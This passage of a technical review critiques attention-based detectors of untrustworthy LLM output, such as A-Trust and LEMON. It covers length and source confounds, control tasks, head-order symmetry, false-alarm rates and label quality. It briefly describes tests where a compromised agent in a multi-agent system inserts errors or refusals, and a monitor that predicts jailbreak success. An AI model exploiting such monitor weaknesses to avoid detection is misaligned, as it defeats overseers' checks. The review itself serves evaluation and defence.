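A score may not rely on length even when length is linked to errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth, yet the uncertainty measures in the study did not depend consistently on length. Long responses were less reliable in both studies. In A-Trust's printed examples, the false message is the short one, so a probe that had learned to distrust short messages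 could do worse than chance on responses like those in the two studies.

The agent tests give some evidence that A-Trust detects more than length. One attack rewrites an agent's messages to insert errors, and A-Trust caught 83% to 90% of the rewritten messages. Length could not have revealed them if they were about as long as the originals, but He et al. do not report the lengths.

### Source and style

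The texts for each dimension in Trust Violation also come from a different source: FEVER for factual accuracy, StereoSet for bias and a separate GPT-4o prompt for each of the rest. A probe can therefore score well by detecting a text's source. For example, the factual probe had to separate FEVER claims from other texts, most of which GPT-4o wrote, and any feature typical of short encyclopaedic statements would help.

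The one-vs-rest training reduces this problem for the dimensions whose example texts GPT-4o wrote. The clarity probe has to separate GPT-4o's vague texts from its illogical and irrelevant ones, so recognising GPT-4o's general style is not enough. But each prompt can produce its own stylistic habits. The irrelevant message printed in the paper, for example, strings together unrelated trivia with phrases such as "Speaking of" and "By the way". A careless agent that answered the wrong question probably wouldn't write like that.

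The context may also reveal a message's source. In the printed examples, the false claim follows a one-line introduction to a "statement", while the benign and irrelevant messages follow a full "problem". A shorter context leaves more attention for the message, which would again raise all 32 inputs.

Volodichev and colleagues found a similar flaw in HaluBench, a collection of answers to questions about a document. A classifier that used only the words of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84. Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a document supports it, so the wording must have differed between supported and unsupported answers. They filtered the data before testing attention features on it, and kept related examples together when splitting it into training and test sets.

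The same word-based classifier would be a useful baseline for A-Trust, which He and colleagues compare only with perplexity and prompting. A high score for language quality would show that the task is easy, not that the data are flawed, because misspelled words are direct evidence of poor quality. A high score for factual accuracy would be more worrying, because false claims use much the same words as true ones.

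A stricter test would compare true and false claims from the same source. FEVER contains both, in the same style and of similar length, so researchers could check whether the factual probe ranks the false ones higher. The entropy of attention weights separated true FEVER claims from false ones poorly, but that method involves no training, so a trained probe might do better.

### Control tasks

Researchers who probe language models for grammar faced a related problem years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe has found information in the model or has only learned the task itself. They trained each probe once on the real task and once on a control task with random labels.

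One of the real tasks was to label every word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using 45 labels. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received one random label and kept it wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

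| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

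*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. This makes the control unlike natural language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation.

The original control design doesn't suit trust scores, because whole texts, unlike words, rarely recur. If every text had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new texts, and the control AUROC would be about 0.5 whatever the real probe had learned. A useful control has to assign labels to something that recurs, such as a text's source or length range.

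*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks in this way. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning helps the model solve a task. Inserting states from early in the reasoning helps more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state occurs. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which tests how easily a probe can learn to detect position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position can predict them. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

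For trust scores, the second control would shuffle the labels among texts from the same source. This would probably not work on Trust Violation. If every FEVER text counts as a factual violation and no other text does, shuffling within each source changes no labels. The control probe would then be identical to the real one, and the selectivity would be zero even if the real probe had learned to detect falsehood. No analysis of such data can distinguish a probe that detects falsehood from one that recognizes the source. That would require each source to supply both violations and clean texts.

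### Head numbers

A second kind of accident is the order of the attention heads in the model. In a transformer layer, each head's output passes through its own part of the layer's output step, and the layer adds up the results. The order of the heads doesn't affect the sum, so reordering them along with their parts of the output step leaves the layer's computation unchanged. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that in models where several heads share keys and values, the reordering has to keep those groups intact. Llama-3.1-8B, A-Trust's default reader, has eight groups of four heads per layer. Even if heads only change places within their groups, each layer has about 110 billion equivalent orders.

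A head's number therefore doesn't indicate its role, which is the problem with A-Trust's average over layers. For example, a model with two layers of two heads might have the following geometric means for one message.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Average if layer 2's heads swap places | 0.035 | 0.015 |

The swap does not change a single word that the model writes, but it changes both inputs to the probe.

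This undermines one of the arguments for A-Trust. After averaging over layers, He and colleagues found that head 2 stood out for irrelevant messages, head 21 for unclear ones and head 27 for poor language, and they take this as a sign that heads specialise. But "head 21" is an average of 32 heads that share only a number. One of them may well specialise in unclear text, but the average can't show which one, or whether any does.

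The averages can still predict violations within one model, because the numbering stays fixed once training ends. Column 21 always combines the same 32 heads. If the value for one head rises by 0.032 on unclear texts and the others stay the same, the average rises by 0.001. The probe can make up for this small change with a large coefficient, as long as random variation in the other 31 heads doesn't obscure it.

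However, averaging over layers may weaken the evidence from specialised heads while preserving the effect of text length. If two heads with the same number in different layers respond to a fault in opposite ways, their changes cancel, but a change that all the heads share, such as the one caused by length, remains in full.

The informative layers also differ by subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several measures, including the attention score based on each token's attention to itself, on errors in mathematics, history and counting. Layers 30 and 31 worked best for mathematics, and layers 14 to 16 for history and counting, so averaging over all layers dilutes the useful ones in each case. On the most severe errors, the attention score was the best measure for history (AUROC 0.75) and counting (0.65), but measures based on hidden states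 did better on mathematics (0.92).

Researchers could test whether the numbering of the heads matters by shuffling the heads within every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and retraining A-Trust on the new averages. If the retrained probes performed just as well, any arbitrary grouping of heads would work. He et al. do not report such a test.

### LEMON and transfer to new models

A probe that relies on accidents of one model should fail on another. Bar-Shalom and colleagues (October 2026) illustrate this with two descriptions of a restaurant that is closed on Mondays. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it is open every day through Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratio of head 13 in layer 30 was close to its maximum in Llama and almost zero in Mistral. The correlation between matching heads in the two models was 0.04 at this word. Across 104 words that both models had hallucinated,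 it averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

Their monitor, LEMON, is a network whose score cannot depend on the order of the attention heads. It represents the prompt and response as a graph, with one node for the whole prompt and one for each run of eight response tokens. Edges connect nodes where the attention weight is at least 0.1. Each edge has a table of attention weights, with one entry for every head in every layer. Each node has a similar table that combines its tokens' attention to themselves with the probability the model gave those tokens.

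The network adds up the tables that arrive at each node and applies the same learned function to every entry. It then combines the nodes in the order of the text, separately for each entry, and averages over all heads and layers to compute a score. Reordering the heads doesn't change the score, because it only moves entries within a table, all entries go through the same function, and the average doesn't depend on their order.

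LEMON loses less information than A-Trust because it applies a function to the attention weights before averaging them. If the function squares each weight, two heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 0.41, and two heads with weights of 0.5 each give 0.25. Averaging the weights first would give 0.5 for both pairs.

Layers are a harder case because they run in sequence, so reordering them changes the model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues still design LEMON to ignore a layer's exact position, since layer 20 means something different in a 28-layer model than in a 40-layer one. They describe this invariance as an assumption, not an exact symmetry.

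LEMON was tested for transfer by training it on five models and scoring the responses of a sixth, with each of the six held out in turn. The responses came from three tasks in RAGTruth, a dataset in which hallucinations are marked. LEMON's average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities. A probe on lookback ratios reached 0.571 when an algorithm matched similar heads across models. Without matching, the lookback probe scored 0.515 and a hidden-state probe 0.514, both close to chance. The hidden-state score is weak evidence about how much information hidden states contain, because the entries of one model's vectors don't correspond to those of another's.

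LEMON's largest lead came on two further datasets, where ten new models answered general questions without a document. It averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities, the only baseline in this test. Part of that 0.14 lead comes from one model, a version of Pythia-Chat, for which token probabilities scored 0.363, far below chance. Without that model, the lead would be about 0.11. Each test set has at most 100 answers, so the results for single models are uncertain.

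Bar-Shalom and colleagues removed one part of LEMON at a time. These ablations show where its performance comes from, measured by average AUROC in the first test.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| Without combining nodes in text order | 0.689 |
| Attention without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities without attention | 0.645 |
| With a function that depends on head order | 0.587 |

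The last row is the best evidence for the symmetry argument. A network with the same inputs but no invariance to reordering did worse than untrained token probabilities.

The token-probability baseline had an AUROC of 0.598. Training a network on token probabilities alone raised this to 0.645, and adding attention raised it to 0.694, so only about half of LEMON's lead over the baseline comes from attention. The network without attention is also a partial check for length, because it receives the probabilities in order and so probably has access to each token's position in the response. The further gain from attention therefore probably reflects more than length.

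LEMON's data avoid some of A-Trust's problems. RAGTruth marks the hallucinated words within a response, so sound and hallucinated passages often share a model, a prompt and a total response length. LEMON also succeeds on general questions, which is hard to attribute to patterns specific to the RAGTruth tasks. Its labels are less reliable for three of the six models, where another model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked the hallucinations. In an audit of 90 responses, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that Qwen usually marked real errors but sometimes flagged supported details, such as a restaurant's city when the restaurant's record included it.

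A developer who can label some responses from the new model needs LEMON less. With ten labelled examples, a version of LEMON adapted to the new model beat a simple lookback probe by 0.022, and with more examples the two did about equally well.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON on only two kinds of misbehaviour, hallucinations and responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give harmful help. For jailbreaks, LEMON predicted from the prompt alone whether the attack would succeed. Its average AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.585 for a simple measure of attention to the model's instructions. These results support the idea that some signs of error in attention are common to different models. They don't show that signs of bias, poor clarity or faulty logic transfer between models, and A-Trust's six probes have not been tested for this. Other attention probes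 lose accuracy even when only the dataset changes, as the trained version of HeadEntropy did.

### What a flag means when violations are rare

Even a probe that tracks trustworthiness can produce mostly false alarms. If 5% of 1,000 messages are false, a probe with A-Trust's published rates for factual accuracy would catch 91% of the 50 false messages, or about 46. It would also flag 33% of the other 950, or about 314. Of those 360 flags, 46 would be correct, or 13%.

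In general, if a share b of texts are violations, V is the share of violations caught and F is the false violation rate, the share of correct flags is

bV / (bV + (1 − b)F)

He and colleagues do not calculate this share. The table applies the formula to their rates for each dimension.

| Dimension | Correct flags if 5% are violations | Correct flags if 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 72% | 33% |
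| Language quality | 45% | 14% |
| Clarity | 36% | 10% |
| Logical consistency | 36% | 10% |
| Bias | 33% | 9% |
| Factual accuracy | 13% | 3% |

When violations are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false violation rate than on the share of violations caught. If 5% of cases were violations and the relevance probe caught 90% of them instead of 99%, 70% of its flags would still be correct. If it still caught 99% but its false violation rate doubled from 2% to 4%, 57% would be correct.

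Using six probes together makes this worse, because A-Trust blocks a message if any one of them flags it. If their false flags were independent, a clean message would pass all six with a probability of

0.98 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.46

and A-Trust would block 54% of clean messages. The probes share their inputs, so their errors probably overlap. Even with complete overlap, the share blocked could not be lower than the highest single rate, 33%. Without the factual probe, the independent estimate is 31% and the minimum is 10%.

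In the agent tests, A-Trust flagged less than 10% of clean messages, below both minimums, so the rates from Trust Violation don't apply to conversations between agents. Message length may help explain the difference, along with the verifier and the faulty texts that Trust Violation counts as clean. Agents that explain their reasoning write long messages, and a probe that associates short messages with falsehood would rarely flag them. If so, false alarms should be more common among short, harmless replies such as "I agree with Solver 2", which anyone with the test conversations could check.

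The agent tests also had a far higher share of malicious messages than most real systems would. One of the four agents was compromised, so if each sent equally many messages, a quarter of the messages were malicious. For the refusal attack on physics questions in a chain, A-Trust caught 84% of malicious messages and flagged 7% of clean ones, so about 80% of its flags would be correct. That share would fall to 38% if only 5% of messages were malicious, and to 11% if 1% were.

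These figures matter most when a flag leads straight to blocking. If a flag only triggers a second check, a probe with many false alarms can still save work. In the stream of 1,000 messages, an external verifier would check 360 messages instead of all 1,000, and the probe would miss four or five of the 50 false ones.

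## Whether the scores agree with human judgement

All the error rates above are measured against the labels, so if a label is wrong, a probe that agrees with it is counted as correct. Whether trust scores agree with human judgement therefore depends partly on who supplied the labels.

### Labels, spot checks and ratings

People can help test a score in several ways. They can label the texts themselves, for example by marking every unsupported phrase in a summary. They can check a sample of machine-supplied labels. Or they can grade each text, say from 1 to 5 for clarity, so that researchers can measure how closely the scores follow the grades.

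A test against human labels shows whether a score separates texts that people reject from texts they accept. A test against machine labels shows only whether the score matches those labels, and the spot check has to establish that the labels match human judgement. Graded ratings can also show whether a higher violation score means a worse text. A probe's training doesn't guarantee this, because logistic regression learns how likely a violation is, not how serious it is. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 99% to a misspelling and 60% to an invented dose.

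### Agreement between raters

People also disagree with each other, and they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose each rater passes 82% of the texts and flags the rest. If they chose at random at those rates, both would pass a text 67% of the time and both would flag it 3% of the time, so c is 70%. If they actually agree on 90% of the texts, κ = (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67.

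Raw agreement is most misleading when violations are rare. Two raters who each flag five of 100 texts, with no overlap, still agree on the other 90. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so their kappa is −0.05.

Unreliable labels also limit how well a score can appear to do. Suppose half the texts are violations and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Two raters with this error rate agree on 82% of texts, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Now test a perfect score, one that ranks every real violation above every clean text, against the labels of one rater. Take one text that the rater labelled a violation and one labelled clean:

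- In 81% of such pairs both labels are right, and the score ranks the pair as the labels predict.
- In 1% both labels are wrong, and the score ranks the pair the other way round.
- In the other 18% the two texts are really of the same kind, so the score ranks them as the labels predict about half the time.

The perfect score therefore has an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If only 5% of the texts are real violations and the labels have the same error rate, about two thirds of the texts labelled as violations are clean, and the AUROC of the perfect score drops to about 0.66.

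This calculation assumes that the errors are random. If a machine judge makes a consistent mistake and a probe learns it, the probe could even score higher on that judge's labels than a perfect detector would.

### Who supplied the labels

| Method | Source of the labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| A-Trust, factual accuracy and bias | FEVER and StereoSet, which people annotated | Made for the original datasets |
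| A-Trust, other four dimensions | Instructions given to GPT-4o | None reported |
| A-Trust, agent tests | Whether an attack produced the message | None reported |
| Lookback ratio | GPT-4o | 70 summaries and 50 answers |
| LapEigvals | GPT-4o-mini | Informal inspection when choosing the judge |
| RAUQ | AlignScore, COMET and answer keys | None in the main tests |
| Noël's proof measures | Lean, with some labels changed later | 51 of the relabelled proofs |
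| LEMON | RAGTruth's annotators for three models, Qwen2.5-32B for three | Audit of 90 responses |

Human labels sometimes record a different property from the one a score is meant to measure. StereoSet labels concern stereotypes, whereas the bias dimension of He and colleagues also covers favouritism and emotional or ideological slant. They kept only the FEVER and StereoSet texts that did not violate another dimension, but do not explain who or what selected them. Their appendix also includes a prompt telling GPT-4o to answer a question with false information, so some factual violations may not come from FEVER.

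One comparison by He and colleagues suggests that the labels taken from GPT-4o's instructions need checking. When GPT-4o rated the texts in Trust Violation on all six dimensions, its ratings separated violations from other texts much less clearly than A-Trust's scores did, and on some dimensions hardly at all. He and colleagues interpret the mismatch between attention and ratings as a form of hallucination.

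GPT-4o wrote most of the violations, so if it can't find a fault that its instructions asked for, another possible explanation is that the fault is missing or too slight to notice. The probe could then be detecting another effect of the instruction, such as a change in length or style. Models can also be poor judges of text, so the ratings don't prove the labels wrong. A few people rating several hundred of the texts could show which explanation is right.

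Chuang and colleagues decided against using HaluEval, a dataset with a similar design. Its correct responses came with human annotations, while GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated ones on request. They worried that a classifier would learn to distinguish the two sources instead of detecting hallucinations. They also argued that attention weights are more meaningful when the model that computes them also wrote the text. Both concerns apply to A-Trust, which reads texts from other sources.

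The agent tests have a different problem. They count a message as malicious if an attack produced or altered it. This is sensible for a security test, but a human reader might disagree with the label when a compromised agent sends a harmless message or an honest agent sends a false one.

### What the spot checks covered

At the prices Chuang and colleagues give, labelling their 3,655 responses with GPT-4o cost about $28, or less than a cent each. Such low prices explain why researchers use machine judges, but also make it more important to check their labels against human judgement.

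For the summaries, each rater saw the document, a reference summary, Llama's summary and GPT-4o's verdict, and decided whether the verdict was right. Members of the team and their colleagues first accepted 68 of 70 verdicts. Two crowd workers then also checked each verdict, and the majority again accepted 68 (97.1%). For question answering, three crowd workers checked each of 50 verdicts, and the majority accepted 47 (94.0%).

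These results are encouraging, but the raters saw the verdict before they decided, which may have made them more likely to accept it. If they had labelled the summaries independently, 97.1% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94, since roughly half of the summaries contained hallucinations. For the answers, about a third of which were wrong, 94.0% agreement would give about 0.86. The check does not establish either value, because the raters did not label independently.

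The samples were also small. With 68 of 70 verdicts accepted, the true rate could plausibly be from 90% to almost 100%. The 70 summaries came from XSum, but the probe was trained on summaries of articles from CNN/DM, a different news collection. The check gives no separate result for the exact words that GPT-4o marked as hallucinated, although the probe was trained on those markings.

GPT-4o provided labels for training the lookback probe, then judged whether using the probe to choose between drafts had improved the XSum summaries. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect GPT-4o's preferences. The smaller gain on question answering avoids this problem because Chuang and colleagues measured it by matching the answers to reference answers.

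GPT-4o also graded 50 conversational replies from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the earlier conversation. The average grade rose from 6.08 to 6.27 when the probe helped choose the text. This test uses graded ratings, but they came from a machine rather than a person. It also measures whether the probe improves replies, not whether the probe's scores rise and fall with the grades.

Binkowski and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort answers into hallucinations, non-hallucinations and "rejected" answers, which include refusals and others that it could not clearly judge. They chose this judge after a "manual qualitative inspection" of several models, but their description of the inspection includes no rate of agreement with people. They acknowledge that a machine judge can introduce noise into the labels. They also dropped the rejected answers, which probably made the test easier than real use, where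 a filter has to score unclear answers too.

Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluated RAUQ against automatic measures of output quality. For most tasks they used AlignScore, which compares the meaning of the model's text with a reference. For translations they used COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings, and for two sets of exam and mathematics questions they compared the answers with a key. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, uses the full range of AlignScore and COMET values, so it reflects how bad an output is. To compute the AUROC, they had to split that range into two classes.

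Human judgement affects the RAUQ tests mostly through the data used to develop the quality measures. If AlignScore and a human reader disagreed about an answer, RAUQ would score higher for matching AlignScore. The attention pattern behind the method also looked clearest in extreme cases. In one comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues counted answers with an AlignScore above 0.9 as correct and those below 0.1 as incorrect, and left out the rest.

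### RAGTruth's human annotation

RAGTruth offers a more direct test against human judgement. In 2024, Niu, Wu and colleagues released this collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. The models answered questions from supplied passages, summarised news and turned structured data about businesses into prose. Their hallucinations occurred in ordinary use, since nobody told them to make mistakes.

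Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each response, and a further reviewer examined cases where their markings differed substantially. The annotators agreed on whether there was a hallucination in 91.8% of responses, and their word-level agreement was 78.8%. If half of the responses contained a hallucination, 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.84. The lower agreement on words matters for scores meant to locate an error, since two careful readers may mark its boundaries differently.

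The annotators also recorded whether each error contradicts the source or adds unsupported information, and whether it is evident or subtle. Researchers could use the second label to test whether attention scores miss the subtle errors that He and colleagues expect to be difficult for A-Trust.

The LEMON experiments and the reader-model tests by Volodichev and colleagues both used RAGTruth, so they provide some evidence that attention scores track human labels for contextual hallucinations. They don't show that people would agree with a score for bias, clarity or logical consistency.

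### Proofs relabelled after a disagreement

In Noël's study of mathematical proofs, human review changed the labels. Lean had rejected all 300 proofs that language models wrote, but it can reject a sound proof for technical reasons. One rejected proof correctly shows that dividing 2003 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1 (11 × 182 = 2002), but Lean ran out of time while checking it.

Correcting such labels is reasonable, but Noël looked for them among proofs that Lean had rejected and the spectral score had classified as valid. The study describes no similar search among proofs that both had rejected, although some of those could also be sound. Relabelling a proof from the first group as valid turns an error by the score into a success, while relabelling one from the second would add an error.

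The test is therefore partly circular, and the effect could be large. If the score's predictions stay the same, relabelling 33 to 51 of the 454 proofs raises its accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points. The number of relabelled proofs also differs between reader models, so at least some proofs count as valid for one model and invalid for another, although a proof's validity can't depend on its reader.

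Two people audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and reached a kappa of 0.82. They sorted the proofs by why Lean had rejected them.

| Reason | Share | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with minor structural problems | 37.3% | 19 |
| Missing imports or a faulty environment | 27.5% | 14 |
| Out of time or computing resources | 13.7% | 7 |
| Incomplete, as the model admits | 13.7% | 7 |
| Syntax or version problems | 7.8% | 4 |

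If the kappa refers to these five categories, and both raters used them at about these rates, they would have agreed by chance on 26% of the proofs. A kappa of 0.82 would then mean that they agreed on about 44 of the 51. That is good agreement, but it doesn't make the selection fair, because raters can agree about every proof even when the spectral score was used to select them. Seven of the proofs are also incomplete, according to the model's own output, so they should probably have kept their original label.

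A fairer audit would cover all 300 rejected proofs, or a random sample of them, and hide the spectral scores from the raters. It would also produce one set of labels for all seven reader models. The experiment with deliberately damaged human proofs does not depend on the relabelling, so it is better evidence that the score responds to errors in a proof.

### Word overlap and answer length

Other studies label an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. A common measure of this kind is ROUGE. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, and so does the reference's only word. One version of ROUGE combines these two shares as

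2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

With a cut-off of 0.3, the longer answer would count as a hallucination, while "Paris" alone would score 1, even though both answers are correct. Because the label depends on length, a detector that only flagged long answers could do well.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues found through human studies that ROUGE catches most hallucinations but also labels many correct answers as hallucinated. When they replaced its labels with those of an LLM judge, which agreed better with people, the measured performance of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. ROUGE's sensitivity to length may help explain why response length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods did.

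These results do not apply directly to LapEigvals, which Janiak helped develop, because its labels already came from an LLM judge. They matter more for studies that label answers by comparing wording, such as van Dijk's, which used string matching. String matching can fail differently from ROUGE, for example by accepting a long answer that mentions the right name but then rejects that name. In both cases, checking the labels against human judgement could reveal the errors before a probe is trained on them.

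### Ratings on several dimensions

Researchers have compared at least one trust score directly with human judgements. *TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which does not use attention weights, tests whether a model chooses its original answer again when the question is repeated with that answer listed among several alternatives. Its scores correlated with human judgements more strongly than those of other methods that work without a reference answer, and about as well as those of methods that use one. He and colleagues cite this work but did not run a similar comparison for A-Trust.

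TrustScore gives one overall score, while A-Trust is meant to measure six separate properties. Testing whether it does requires human ratings for each property. SummEval, which Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021, has such ratings for 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers graded each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

SummEval could support a first test of A-Trust, but its categories only partly match A-Trust's. SummEval's fluency is close to A-Trust's language quality, and its consistency with the article is close to factual accuracy when the article is correct. Relevance means choosing the important content of the article in SummEval, but staying on topic in A-Trust. SummEval has no ratings for bias. None of the A-Trust, lookback, LapEigvals, RAUQ or proof tests described above compares an attention score with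 human ratings on several dimensions.

To settle whether the scores agree with human judgement, a study would need ordinary messages from several models, not texts written to contain a particular fault. Three people could each grade 400 messages from 1 to 5 on all six dimensions, producing 7,200 grades. The raters should not see the scores, the source of the message or each other's grades, and they would need time to look up factual claims. With 400 messages, the margin of error for a modest correlation between scores and grades would be about 0.1 in either direction.

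The researchers would fix A-Trust's probes before collecting human ratings, then compare each score with the ratings on every dimension. For example, the clarity score should follow the clarity ratings more closely than the accuracy ratings. If it correlated at 0.5 with both, it would probably be measuring general quality. Clarity and accuracy ratings might also be correlated with each other, since confused messages are often wrong, so the analysis would have to account for that.

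The level of agreement between raters limits how well any score can correlate with their grades. Suppose the average grades from two separate panels correlate at 0.64. Even a perfect score could then be expected to correlate at only √0.64 = 0.80 with the grades from one panel. A correlation of 0.60 for an attention score would therefore be more impressive than if the panels agreed almost perfectly.

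The study should test message length and an LLM judge in the same way. If length predicted the accuracy ratings as well as the factual probe did, the probe would add nothing to those predictions. The study could also include pairs of messages that differ in one important detail, such as a digit in a dose. Human raters who checked the dose would grade the two messages very differently, so a useful factual score would also have to differ greatly between them.
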